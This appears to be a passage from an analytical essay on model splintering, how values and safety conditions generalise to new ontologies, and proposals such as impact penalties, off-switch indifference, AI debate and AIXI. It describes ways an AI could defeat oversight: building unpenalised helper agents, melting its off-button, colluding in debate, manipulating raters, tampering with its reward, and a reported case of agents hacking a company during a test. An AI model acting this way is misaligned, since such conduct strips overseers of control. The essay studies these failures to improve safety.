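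An upload might keep a person's memories, character and language without the body, and someone could copy it. If one person has a million copies, the meaning of a goal to "give everyone's interests equal weight" depends heavily on whether they count as one person or a million. If minds merge, there may be no definite number of people. Wei Dai noted that selfishness has the same problem. An ordinary person's model of the world contains one object marked "me", and being selfish means treating that object differently from the rest. An agent that models only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish, and after copying, more than one thing would fit that description.

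It may help to stop treating personhood as a yes-or-no category. One reader of Wei Dai's essay proposed weighting other beings by their similarity to oneself. If M is the set of one's own actions, thoughts and experiences and A is the other being's, the weight is |A ∩ M|/|M|, the share of M that the other being has too. Chimpanzees would then get some weight without counting as full persons. This removes the need to draw a line, but still requires choosing what to measure. The weight also depends on who does the measuring, so two people would give the same chimpanzee different weights, and each would give the other less than full weight.

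### Honour, gender and happiness

In his 2020 work on model splintering, Armstrong imagines three programmers. Homer tells an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, tells his to protect women. A modern programmer tells a superintelligence to increase human happiness. Each might have felt the instruction was clear.

Honour once combined reputation, a code of conduct, reciprocity, chastity, a readiness to take revenge and precedence over people of lower rank. Armstrong thinks that most people in an honour culture would have felt strongly that these were one thing. The parts later separated. *Victorian Values and the Upper Classes* (1992) quotes Lord Shaftesbury asking in 1844 for schools that produced "more of the inward, not so much of the outward gentleman". He still wanted "a delicate sense of honour", but he saw it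 as a matter of character more than polish.

Several modern concepts, such as integrity, reputation, credibility and status, each cover part of what honour meant, and Homer's AI would act quite differently depending on which it adopted. It could improve reputations with publicity and increase vengeance by starting feuds. It couldn't give everyone more precedence, because one person's gain is another's loss. Armstrong considers a single successor to honour, "behaving according to the implicit expectations of one's society", but notes that this mostly shows how much honour varies with time and place.

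Gender roles have been splintering since Victorian times. In middle-class England before 1870, if you knew that someone wore dresses in public, you could predict that she could not vote, could not own property if married, and was expected to run the household and guard her virginity. The historian Anne Digby describes the Victorian division between a public sphere of paid work and national politics, seen as men's, and a private sphere of home and family, seen as women's. One by one, these features stopped going together. Married women in England gained property rights in stages from 1870, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. Armstrong argues that two genders could still be roughly defined in 1960s Britain, but that knowing a person's gender let you predict much less about them than it would have a century before.

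In his formalism, the features remained but the probabilities linking them fell, which was enough to make Babbage's instruction ambiguous. An AI that had learned from Victorian examples could have taken keeping women safe from violence and keeping them out of politics to be the same goal.

Armstrong expects the features we associate with happiness to separate in the same way. If you picture a happy person, you probably imagine someone with friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom and worthwhile things to do. You would also take for granted that they are carbon-based and have continuous experience and a sense of who they are. Some of these features have already separated. Philosophers have long distinguished pleasure from flourishing, and *Towards a Developmental Understanding of Happiness* (Jugureanu, Hughes and Hughes, 2014) examines how policy makers, academics, the self-help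 industry and positive psychologists each came to use the term. Armstrong is confident that being carbon-based won't matter. He doesn't know whether someone without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy, and he thinks the question currently has no answer.

His prediction is speculative, since it depends on technologies that may never exist. But even without uploads, the features he lists don't seem certain to keep occurring together. A drug that produced contentment without friends or worthwhile work would separate several of them.

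### Discovery or choice

One view of these cases is that the old word referred to something all along, and we can find out what. In the standard example, people used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, but it seems natural to say they were talking about H₂O the whole time. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, a word refers to whatever people originally attached it to, even if their beliefs about it are wrong. "Person" might similarly refer to whatever property makes people matter, and we could then discover that chimpanzees have it too.

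The causal theory has trouble with general terms. Pointing at a cat and naming it doesn't settle whether the name covers cats, furry things or living things. The speaker has to add a description, but descriptions change when models do. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, argues that it is hard to explain how a word can keep its reference through a change of theory if descriptions fix that reference, while letting causes fix it makes reference so easy that a word could hardly fail to refer. Hao defends a combination of the two. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally leave their reference indeterminate.

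Whether valued concepts are normal in this sense depends on how many candidates there are. Norton contrasts the old city of Jerusalem, which is easy to pick out because it has a wall around it, with an invented country on open land, where somebody has to draw the border. "Person" looks more like the invented country. Many combinations of abilities are possible between those of a chimpanzee and those of an adult human, and our ancestors presumably had a lot of them. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone decides, could reply that "person" does have a boundary and we have not found it yet.

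The other view is that extending a concept is partly a choice. Armstrong holds that when the features of happiness no longer occur together, people will have to choose which of them to go on calling "happiness". Scientists make similar choices. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing an inexact concept with a similar, more exact one that is more useful for theory. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they got a better category for biology, but they did not discover what sailors had meant by "fish".

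Armstrong doesn't think every choice is acceptable. For example, he thinks neither statues of happy people nor stories about them should count as happiness. Someone who favours discovery could reply that if some answers are plainly wrong, something must make them wrong, and perhaps it settles the remaining cases too.

Field's treatment of mass shows why it might not. Suppose "happy" partially refers to every reasonable successor of the old concept. A statue is not happy under any of them, so "the statue is happy" is false. A contented mind with no lasting identity may be happy under some and not others, so there is no fact about whether it is happy until people settle on a meaning. This account of happiness and honour seems more plausible to me, though it relies on a partly moral judgement about which successors are reasonable.

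Armstrong plays down the practical importance of the dispute. Moral realists hope to discover a complete system of morality and their opponents hope to construct one, but neither side has a system that anyone could program. But the two views recommend different things in an open case. If the realists are right and there is an answer to find, the case calls for more research, much of which a capable AI could do. If their opponents are right and people have to choose the answer, it matters who chooses, and an AI that presented an answer as a discovery would take the decision away from them.

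### Do people have a reliable procedure?

If people could reliably translate their own values into new models, an AI might copy their method. Wei Dai doubted in 2012 that people can do this. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around the house. When a prankster upgrades the robot's model from everyday objects to particle physics, the robot loses its goal, as de Blanc's heating agent does, and crashes.

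People keep functioning after they learn physics, and Wei Dai thinks this is because they never replace their everyday model with a physical one. Their values still refer to the everyday model, which contains themselves, other people and inert matter, and they use physics only to improve particular predictions. A doctor can use neuroscience to treat pain without deciding which patterns of particles are pain. Wei Dai calls this approach rather clever but doubts that it would work in a world with vast numbers of copies and minds without clear boundaries, which the everyday model can't describe.

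*Ontological Crisis* presents loss of religious faith as a clear human case. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God, goes on helping the poor, and comes to justify it by the common good instead of the Bible. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, because the former believer's new model still contains herself, other people and matter. A reader objected that a believer who derived every duty from God's will would have no duties left. Wei Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that, and suspected that people who lose their faith fall back on other motives they already had. If so, the example shows that a value can survive losing one of its supports when it has others, which is not much help when the thing valued has no clear counterpart in the new model.

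The histories of honour and gender are not good evidence of a procedure either, because the changes took generations. Another reader suggested that people form their preferences together with their model of the world when they are young, and find both harder to revise later. Much of the adaptation would then come from children who grow up with the new model. Their concepts suit them, but their great-grandparents might not have accepted those concepts as extensions of the old ones. Armstrong asks the harder question of how Homer could best have extended his own idea of honour, and he rules out telling Homer to use our concepts instead.

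Wei Dai thought there might be a general algorithm for moving values from any ontology to any other. But he also thought that, because evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly, there might be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. A more optimistic reader suggested that people who reason about morality are approximating some ideal way of reasoning, much as mathematicians do. Wei Dai replied that mathematicians usually have only one such ideal to approximate, and that it doesn't depend on the order in which arguments arrive. He thought it unclear whether either is true of morality. The reader answered that people agree on some moral questions and have made moral progress, and took this as evidence that morality has such an ideal. Wei Dai asked which questions the reader meant, and pointed to a draft essay arguing against the idea of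 moral progress.

Researchers could partly test whether order matters by giving people the same arguments in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If the conclusions differed even after long reflection, an instruction to do "what people would want on reflection" would itself be underdefined.

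## Are alignment proposals safe only within one model?

Safety rules have the same weakness as goals. "Avoid side effects" and "let people switch you off" have to refer to features of some model, and after a change of model an AI might obey the rule without being safe. Armstrong has argued since 2020 that nearly every method of making AI safe has this problem. He published the current version on 31 August 2026, as a series of claims in the first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*. They amount to roughly this argument:

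1. A safety proposal gives the AI a condition to meet, and states it in terms of the features of some model.
2. Those features go together with what people care about only over a limited range of situations.
3. A capable AI will leave that range, because the world changes or because the AI finds odd ways to score well.
4. Outside the range, meeting the condition no longer secures what people wanted.

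An alignment proposal may be safe only within the model its designers had in mind. Armstrong says that designers usually start by imagining a typical situation, and that their method does work there.

### From a limited range to a failure

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death to illustrate how a definition can work in only a limited range of situations. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI that had learned this definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors have since moved to brain death, and that definition would also have to change if damaged brains could be rebuilt.

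Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, exempt only mathematical concepts from this kind of breakdown. This exemption is of limited use to a designer because, although a formula keeps its meaning everywhere, the designer chose it for its correlation with something that matters, and that correlation can fail. A proof relates formal objects to each other, but someone still has to show that those objects correspond to the right things in the world. Armstrong thinks highly formal proposals are often the sloppiest for this reason.

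A little mathematics shows when optimisation is dangerous. Suppose u is what people really value and u′ is the condition the AI maximises, and the two differ by less than ε in every situation. Let a be the best situation by u and b the best by u′. Then

u(b) > u′(b) − ε ≥ u′(a) − ε > u(a) − 2ε.

The AI chooses b, and people lose less than 2ε. An approximate condition is therefore harmless if it is a good approximation everywhere. A disaster is possible only if the condition is badly wrong in some situation that the AI can bring about. A strong optimiser is likely to find such a situation if there is one, as the factory AI did with a rule that gave a blue cube twice the score of a rube.

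The objective a system pursues usually differs from what its developers want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) identifies two sources of error. The objective that developers write down is only a proxy for what they want, and training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues even that proxy. Under strong optimisation, the two errors together can cause significant failures. This is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it for control.

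The argument has a gap, because a condition that no longer secures safety may still happen to work. If an AI encounters new situations only by chance, its old condition may work in many of them. An AI that searches for high scores is more worrying, because it disproportionately selects situations where the condition is wrong. The argument is therefore much stronger against powerful optimisers than against AI systems in general.

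### Limiting side effects

Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation* as a way to stop an agent from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. The agent has a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before it acts, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could do so after doing nothing. In simplified form, its score for action a in situation s is

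R(s, a) − λ · average of |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Vᵢ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i and λ sets the size of the penalty. Smashing a vase incurs a penalty because it makes some goals harder to achieve. Seizing a power station also incurs one, because it makes nearly every goal easier. In small simulated worlds, agents with this penalty avoided side effects that the designers had not listed.

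The method assumes that an agent's own abilities are a good guide to how much power its actions create. Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that this can fail if the agent can build another agent. Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could score 10 on each auxiliary goal. Building a helper that obeyed it would raise this to 50, for a penalty of 40λ. So it instead builds a helper that pursues R but ignores its maker's orders. The first agent could still score only 10 on each auxiliary goal, so its penalty is zero, even though it has created a powerful agent that has no penalty.

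The formula means the same as before, but "this agent's power" is no longer the same thing as "power working towards R". The two were the same in the scenario the designers imagined, which contained only one agent.

Turner distinguishes between the idea that an agent should not gain power and the formulas that try to express it, so the helper may be a counterexample to a formula but not to the idea. This is a fair defence of the research, but a researcher still has to notice each new case and rewrite the formula, and Armstrong wants the AI to be able to do this itself.

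### Indifference to being switched off

Armstrong helped to develop the next method himself. Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it keeps working and 5 if someone presses its off-button. It has a reason to guard the button. *Indifference* removes the reason by adding a compensating reward of 95 whenever someone presses it. In general, the compensation is

θ = E(score | no press) − E(score | press),

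where E is the expected value. The agent then expects 100 either way and gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one.

The agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Armstrong imagines it melting the button down to make a commemorative coin. It has no reason to help people reach the button or to put off-buttons on the machines it builds, and it may have started something irreversible before anyone presses the button. The designers assumed that people could switch off an agent that did not resist, which is true while the button works and there is only one machine to stop.

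Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined indifference in 2015 and concluded that no known method met all their requirements for an agent that accepts correction. Armstrong now wants an agent that respects the purpose of its off-switch, keeps control of its subagents and helps people decide whether to use the switch. Such an agent would have to work out what "help" means in situations its designers never considered.

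Indifference fits the four-step argument less well than attainable utility does. The agent can melt the button on its first day, without learning new physics or leaving the building, so the condition seems to have been incomplete from the start. Armstrong can still call this a model change, because he counts an agent discovering an extra option as one, but under a definition that broad, almost any oversight by a designer is a model change.

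### Feedback from informed, uncoerced people

Another approach is to have the AI do what people approve of when they understand the situation and are free to answer as they like. Armstrong accepts that "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" means something, but he doubts that anyone can define it formally or that it is the only thing people want.

To be informed, an AI's supervisor needs a summary in her own concepts rather than every detail. A list of the expected position of every atom in the building would be accurate, but she couldn't use it. In a strange situation, the AI's choice of what to include in the summary may determine her answer. Armstrong adds that an accurate explanation now could even make later situations harder for her to understand.

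"Uncoerced" is similarly hard to define. Pointing a gun at the supervisor is clearly coercion, but people are under social and financial pressure all the time, and sometimes they want an AI to press them hard. A parent would want to hear "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true. Saying it would be monstrous if the AI had arranged the danger, and still bad if the AI had seen the danger coming and let it develop. The words and the parent's fear might be the same in all three cases, so a rule about the conversation alone could not distinguish them. People also don't want an AI to take over the world so that it can get their opinions under ideal conditions.

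Paul Christiano, who has developed several methods that rely on human judgement, doesn't think an AI needs an exact definition of manipulation. People prefer not to be manipulated, so an AI that understands its user's preferences reasonably well should avoid manipulating them. Medicine gives this some support. Doctors obtain informed consent every day without a formal definition, and courts refine the standard as new cases come up. But doctors and patients have similar minds, and a doctor who misleads a patient usually has limited power over what happens next.

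### Debate between AIs

People may be unable to judge an answer directly if the AI knows much more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for different answers in short turns while a human decides who wins. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal mainly relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge only has to follow the point that ends up deciding the debate, not the whole subject.

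"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple test of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. A judge that saw only six pixels of each picture was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them. The experiment showed that competition can select useful evidence, but because the judge was a program, it did not test how well people would judge real arguments.

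Armstrong attacks the assumption that the game is zero-sum. If it is, each AI wants to control the outcome, and might do so by controlling the judge or disabling its opponent undetected. But the payoffs of +1 for winning and −1 for losing sum to zero only while the verdict determines them, so the debaters may do better by colluding if they can arrange for both to receive +1. He says he broke early versions several times in this way and that the repairs were easy. This reduced his confidence, since "nobody can currently find a flaw" is far from "safe", especially after many repairs.

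Irving, Christiano and Amodei left open whether people judge debates well enough for truth to win. Beth Barnes and Christiano later found a difficulty unrelated to control of the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument that contains a mistake, and the honest debater may be unable to find it even though it knows the conclusion is false. Researchers have since proposed new rules to deal with this. Aeroplanes became safe largely through repeated repairs, but their designers could learn from crashes and did not have to investigate systems that were trying to mislead them.

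### Can alignment be split into separate problems?

Each of these proposals tries to deal with one part of alignment without solving the rest. Armstrong thinks this probably can't work. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* states that alignment "likely can't be decomposed into smaller simpler parts", and his research programme depends on this claim more than any other. He spent years looking for methods that would separate the parts, and says the ones he found work to some extent, but only by limiting what the AI can do. An AI shut in a box can safely answer only very narrow questions, and a low-impact AI can do only specific tasks that people have set up in a specific way.

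The attempt to define good feedback shows why he expects separation to fail. It begins with a fairly simple question about information, but soon requires a view on insect suffering, emergencies and how much power an AI may take to improve its evidence. A designer can leave those other values out in familiar situations, because the AI doesn't affect them much, but a powerful AI in a new situation may affect all of them together.

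*Tool AIs*, which suggest plans for people to carry out, look easier to separate from the rest. People can check a plan before acting on it, at least while they can understand it. But Armstrong points out that a pure tool has no motive to make its plans understandable. If developers train it to produce plans that users rate highly, it gains an incentive to influence the ratings. This might happen even if the developers use the ratings only to choose between versions of the tool.

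Armstrong's claim that alignment requires full generalisation risks being true by definition. He concedes that some method combined with partial generalisation might be enough for alignment, but says such a combination would really be a solution to full generalisation, since solving alignment means solving value generalisation. If every successful method counts as full generalisation, there can be no counterexample to the claim.

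*Value generalisation Theory of Change* also divides his own plan into three components: recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, choosing the features to use in deciding, and reaching a good decision. Elsewhere in the August posts, he says people could already deploy a safety design in which an agent does only the first and then stops. So he accepts that the work can be divided, but rejects a division that lets designers avoid generalisation altogether. This is more defensible than rejecting any division.

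### Language models and human concepts

The four-step argument is most convincing if a designer has to write the safety condition in code. Nick Bostrom described the task that way in 2014, when nobody could turn "happiness" into a definition that a computer could use. Language models instead learn the word from an enormous number of uses, as people do to some extent, and further training can get them to act on instructions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A designer can now state a safety condition in English, and the model's understanding of it may cover most of the situations that people have written about.

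Armstrong wants an AI that understands "throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom" without being warned not to rename its house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. Current language models would very probably get this right, which is a serious objection to the claim that a condition's features work only over a narrow range. However, *The Lord of the Rings* is famous enough to make this an easy test.

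Armstrong devised a harder one for *Value generalisation 2*. According to legend, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story, in which a man seizes "one of his fellows" by the neck and calls him small, pale and a bit stupid. The model answered that the fellow was human. Its answer also mentioned the likeness to Diogenes and recommended using a plucked bird, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow might already be a plucked bird.

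This is a single prompt, and Armstrong admits it is misleading. A reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but expected it to fail on another. He said that self-driving cars, for example, still need human oversight because they can't handle new situations consistently. He also remarked that both sides can treat the evidence as confirmation. One side sees failures disappearing as models improve, and the other sees each failure patched and then a new one appear. It would help to measure how often successive models fail when they first encounter a kind of situation they weren't trained on.

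Even a model with an excellent grasp of human concepts might not act on them. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* says that an AI can know which course people would think best without following it. A reader of *Value generalisation 2* pointed to OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to do well on a hacking test, though they could presumably have explained that their testers did not want this. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason to expect this gap. Training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned with human values".

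Another reader of the August posts was more hopeful, arguing that a language model copies its character from people, so its values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain in the same cases. That would be a large improvement on a hand-written rule. But the model would also copy human faults, such as behaving worse when nobody is watching, and this would not help with questions that people have not settled, such as how to count copies of a person.

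So language models weaken the argument considerably for familiar concepts in moderately new situations. They weaken it less when the system optimises hard against its own understanding of the instruction, or when the human concept no longer clearly applies.

### Modest extensions, narrow systems and correction

An AI might not need to go far beyond familiar situations. Armstrong himself suggested in 2020 that a few reasonable extensions of a moral model might be enough, and that Oracles (AIs that only answer questions) and low-impact AIs might have to handle only some ambiguity. In 2026 he similarly said that a commercial assistant mostly needs the ethics of its role, such as not defrauding anyone, following the law and asking when unsure. People with different moral theories largely agree about these. This seems right for an assistant that books travel or manages invoices. It fits less well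 with his claim that no partial method can work, unless the extra difficulty comes from giving the AI much more power.

A second way to avoid the problem is to keep each system narrow. An AI that plays the video game Breakout can reach superhuman scores without causing harm. Its score would be a terrible goal for arranging the world, but the AI can only move a paddle, so it never reaches the situations where that goal is wrong. Driverless taxis, a less clear-cut example, carry passengers in several cities, within areas the operators have chosen and with remote staff who can assist.

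Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute extends this approach to general intelligence. In his model of *comprehensive AI services*, many systems provide particular services, guided by concrete human goals and good models of what people approve of. Agents are one product among others, and general ability doesn't require a single agent pursuing its own plans. If society develops AI this way, many safety conditions might never be used outside the range they were designed for.

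This depends on someone keeping the systems narrow. Companies have a commercial reason to give an assistant more accounts, tools and tasks, and each addition widens its range. Services that are safe on their own might also interact in ways none of their designers considered. These are reasons to doubt that systems will stay narrow, but they don't show that a system that does stay narrow is unsafe.

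The last objection is that people can correct mistakes. Christiano has argued that an AI which accepts correction may have a broad *basin of attraction*. If it roughly wants to help people notice and fix its errors, it will also help them fix errors in that desire, so its designers only need to get the desire approximately right. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of "side effect" could then be harmless, because it would report odd cases and accept a new definition.

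Armstrong replies that correctability also holds only within a limited range. The agent that melts its off-button never resists correction, yet it makes correction impossible. The basin argument partly answers this, since it concerns an AI that actively helps, not one that is merely indifferent. But people have to notice the error while they can still undo it. A travel assistant that misreads "cheap" wastes some money before its user complains, but an AI that misreads "preserve the off-switch" may make correction impossible before anyone can complain.

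### Does splintering explain too much?

In 2020 Armstrong wrote that most problems in AI safety seemed to be variants of model splintering, and that he could connect almost every recent post he had read to it. He also warned that "cure-alls cure nothing" and that it was not necessarily a good sign when everything fitted. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* still concludes that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation. His list includes Goodhart's law, reward tampering, *symbol grounding* (connecting symbols to the things they stand for) and inputs designed to fool a classifier.

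Goodhart's law is a useful test because Scott Garrabrant divides it into at least four mechanisms, one of which involves no change of model. Suppose a test score is skill plus luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A candidate who scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average in skill. An employer who hires the top scorers and expects their skill to match their scores will be disappointed. The features, the range and the probabilities are unchanged, so the model has not splintered. Armstrong could reasonably reply that this kind is mild, because the top scorer is still the best choice. His account better fits Garrabrant's other mechanisms, in which optimisation reaches extreme cases, interferes with the causes behind a correlation or gives other agents a reason to exploit the measure.

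Some serious failures can also happen without any failure to generalise. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, AIs being confused about what their supervisors want is not one of the main obstacles. If so, an AI could extend every human concept perfectly and still pursue something else. *Value generalisation 2* acknowledges that some people have bad values and that an AI aligned with them would do harm. For example, an AI could correctly work out what a dictator would want in a new situation, and do harm because it generalised well. In debate, the honest side can lose to a long, muddled argument even when the subject is familiar.

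Whether the remaining failures belong together depends partly on what grouping them lets researchers do. One reader asked how splintering differed from existing machine-learning ideas such as *underspecification*, where training can produce many predictors that do about equally well on the data. Armstrong's account adds a focus on which features have separated and whether a goal or safety condition depended on them, which gives designers something specific to check. In the attainable-utility example, they could ask what else besides the agent might act on its goal. But anyone can describe a failure this way afterwards by finding two things that used to go together. The account explains more if researchers can use it to identify the pair in advance, or if one method of detecting the separation works for reward tampering and side effects as well as for odd cubes.

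Armstrong seems to accept a test of this kind. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* describes grouping the problems as a judgement call and the crux of the plan. He proposes trying the project to see whether it succeeds quickly or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

### A weaker claim that survives

Evidence that a safety condition works in one range of situations is not evidence that it works beyond that range, unless there is some reason to think the features it relies on will keep tracking what people care about. The argument supports this claim, but not the stronger claim that every alignment proposal fails outside its original model. We should distrust such a condition by default when the optimiser is strong, because the optimiser may seek out cases where the condition fails. A language model's broad grasp of human concepts can provide part of the reason to trust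 the condition in new situations, and so can a narrow task or a chance to correct mistakes.

This puts a burden on designers that they can meet in particular cases. In 2025, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for training an AI by debate and using it to do safety research. They needed to show that the AI had become good at debate, that doing well meant it was mostly honest, that it would not become much less honest in use, and that the setting could tolerate some errors. The last two claims depend on where the AI is used. They might hold for research that other people check before anyone relies on it, but using the same AI to make an irreversible decision would need a different safety case.

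## Can an agent avoid changing the terms of its goals?

A designer could try to avoid these problems by stating the goal in terms that never have to change. The agent might keep one ontology permanently, care only about its sensor readings, or start with a goal that already covers every model it could adopt. Researchers usually test these ideas on idealised agents with unlimited computing power, so if an idea fails there, faster computers won't fix it.

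### AIXI and the diamond maximiser

Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known of these agents, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI and an unknown environment exchange signals in turns. On each turn, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a number, the reward. It considers every computable environment, meaning every program that could be turning its actions into its percepts. Each environment ν starts with the weight

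w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An explanation that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and always follows the plan with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI is optimal in this sense, although other agents may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the theory is still far from how engineers build AI.

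Now suppose the designers want an agent that maximises diamond instead of reward. Arbital's page *Ontology identification problem* uses this *diamond maximiser* as its test case. The designers can't simply replace the reward in AIXI's calculation with the amount of diamond that each program predicts, because the programs predict only percepts. If AIXI has a webcam, people know what a program's output means because it has to match the webcam's signal, but they have no general method for finding anything else, such as diamond, inside the program.

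In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what AIXI's webcam will show next. To count the real diamond, the designers' rule would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already estimated how much diamond there is around AIXI.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

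The designers could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. In Arbital's *AIXI-atomic*, the designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, and every hypothesis they write is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so a carbon atom in a diamond is a 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The agent's goal is to have as many of these carbon atoms as possible.

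Arbital then gives the designers several unrealistic advantages to isolate the problem of ontology. Their atomic laws, with ad hoc patches if necessary, reproduce everything they have observed so far. The agent runs on an impenetrable computer with unlimited computing power. It also knows how to convert simulated light falling on its webcam into the signal it should receive. Otherwise it works like AIXI. It assigns weights to the possible atomic universes, updates those weights using its percepts, and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond over some fixed period.

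In a universe of classical atoms, this agent would presumably make diamond. In ours, it eventually sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that the world is quantum, because its hypotheses include no quantum universes. The simplest explanation left is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam accordingly. AIXI-atomic comes to believe this and acts to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

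This agent sees a diamond in a jeweller's window as only data in the giant computer, so it has no reason to make or spare such diamonds. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do instead.

The same behaviour has another description. Let P(w) be the probability of universe w and D(w, a) the amount of diamond in w after action a. The agent ranks actions by

Σ P(w)·D(w, a).

A universe made of quarks doesn't affect this ranking if P(w) = 0. It also has no effect if the agent believes in it but gives it the same score c whatever happens there, because every action then gains the same P(w)·c. AIXI-atomic therefore behaves like an agent that accepts quantum physics but cares only about carbon with no smaller parts, and chooses its actions based only on the tiny chance that such carbon exists.

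A reader of Armstrong's 2011 typology of ontology crises argued that an agent whose prior and utility function share one ontology can never abandon that ontology. If the ontology is too poor to describe the evidence, the agent becomes increasingly confused. If it is rich enough, the agent models the evidence using the old terms, as AIXI-atomic does. Either way, the utility function still applies, but it may no longer match what its designers intended.

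Such an agent never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but this is not reassuring. AIXI-atomic still predicts well and can score every situation it considers, so it gets no signal that its goal no longer refers to the diamonds people wanted.

Starting the agent with quantum physics would prevent this particular mistake. But it would make the agent's safety depend on quantum physics being the final theory, and Arbital points out that our picture of the basic ontology has been stable for less than a century.

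Another reader suggested letting the agent build any model for prediction but making it assign value only in its original concepts. This resembles Wei Dai's account of how people cope with physics. The agent would not have to believe in a giant computer. But it would have to convert a quantum prediction into an amount of carbon every time it evaluated a plan, so someone would still have to supply the map from new situations to old ones.

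### Goals about sensor readings

Goals about sensor readings still apply after discoveries in physics. AIXI's goal is already of this kind, because its reward is part of its percept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that designers aren't limited to sums of rewards, by generalising AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function of its history of actions and percepts.

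They require continuity because some goals have no best plan. In one of their examples, an agent earns a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first turn on which it takes a certain action, and there is no penalty for delay. The agent should take the action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more turn.

Even a goal about percepts can be underdefined. Some of AIXI's programs stop making predictions after a finite number of turns, so the designers have to decide how to value such a history. The usual interpretation is that the agent has died and receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the agent could instead treat the rest of the history as unknown and assume the worst.

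In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards on turn t are multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If the end of the history means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead assumes the worst possible rewards after the history ends, it still expects 1 per turn, because this environment has no smaller reward. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3. Two agents with the same reward function and the same set of programs would therefore choose differently if they interpreted the end of the history differently.

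The reader who raised the white cat example proposed a practical version of the sensor approach. Designers define the reward using a small set of features that every later model must keep. This set contains only symbols for the agent's physical sensor readings and motor commands. The reader considered this good practice and already common in machine learning. A heating agent built this way would earn its reward for the number its thermometer sends, whatever it later learned about atoms.

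A goal defined by sensor readings still applies when the agent's model of physics changes, but it may not when the agent's hardware changes. De Blanc assumed that an agent's input and output symbols never change, and listed the replacement of sensors and motors as a problem for others to solve. If engineers replace the agent's thermometer with an infrared camera, a rule about the thermometer's readings doesn't specify which images are good.

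The symbols for actions can also lose their connection to the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent that learns about its own hardware, perhaps from design documents on the internet, and includes its computer in its world model. The agent could end up with a model in which this modelled computer controls the motors, instead of the action the agent is considering. Its choices would then make no difference to its predictions. A preference for compact models usually prevents this if the agent has enough data, especially if the data include some random actions.

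### Tampering with the reward

The larger problem is that the agent may control the signal instead of the world. In Arbital's example, an AIXI with the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures. The heating agent could shine a lamp on the thermometer and leave the room cold. Researchers call this *reward tampering* or *wireheading*.

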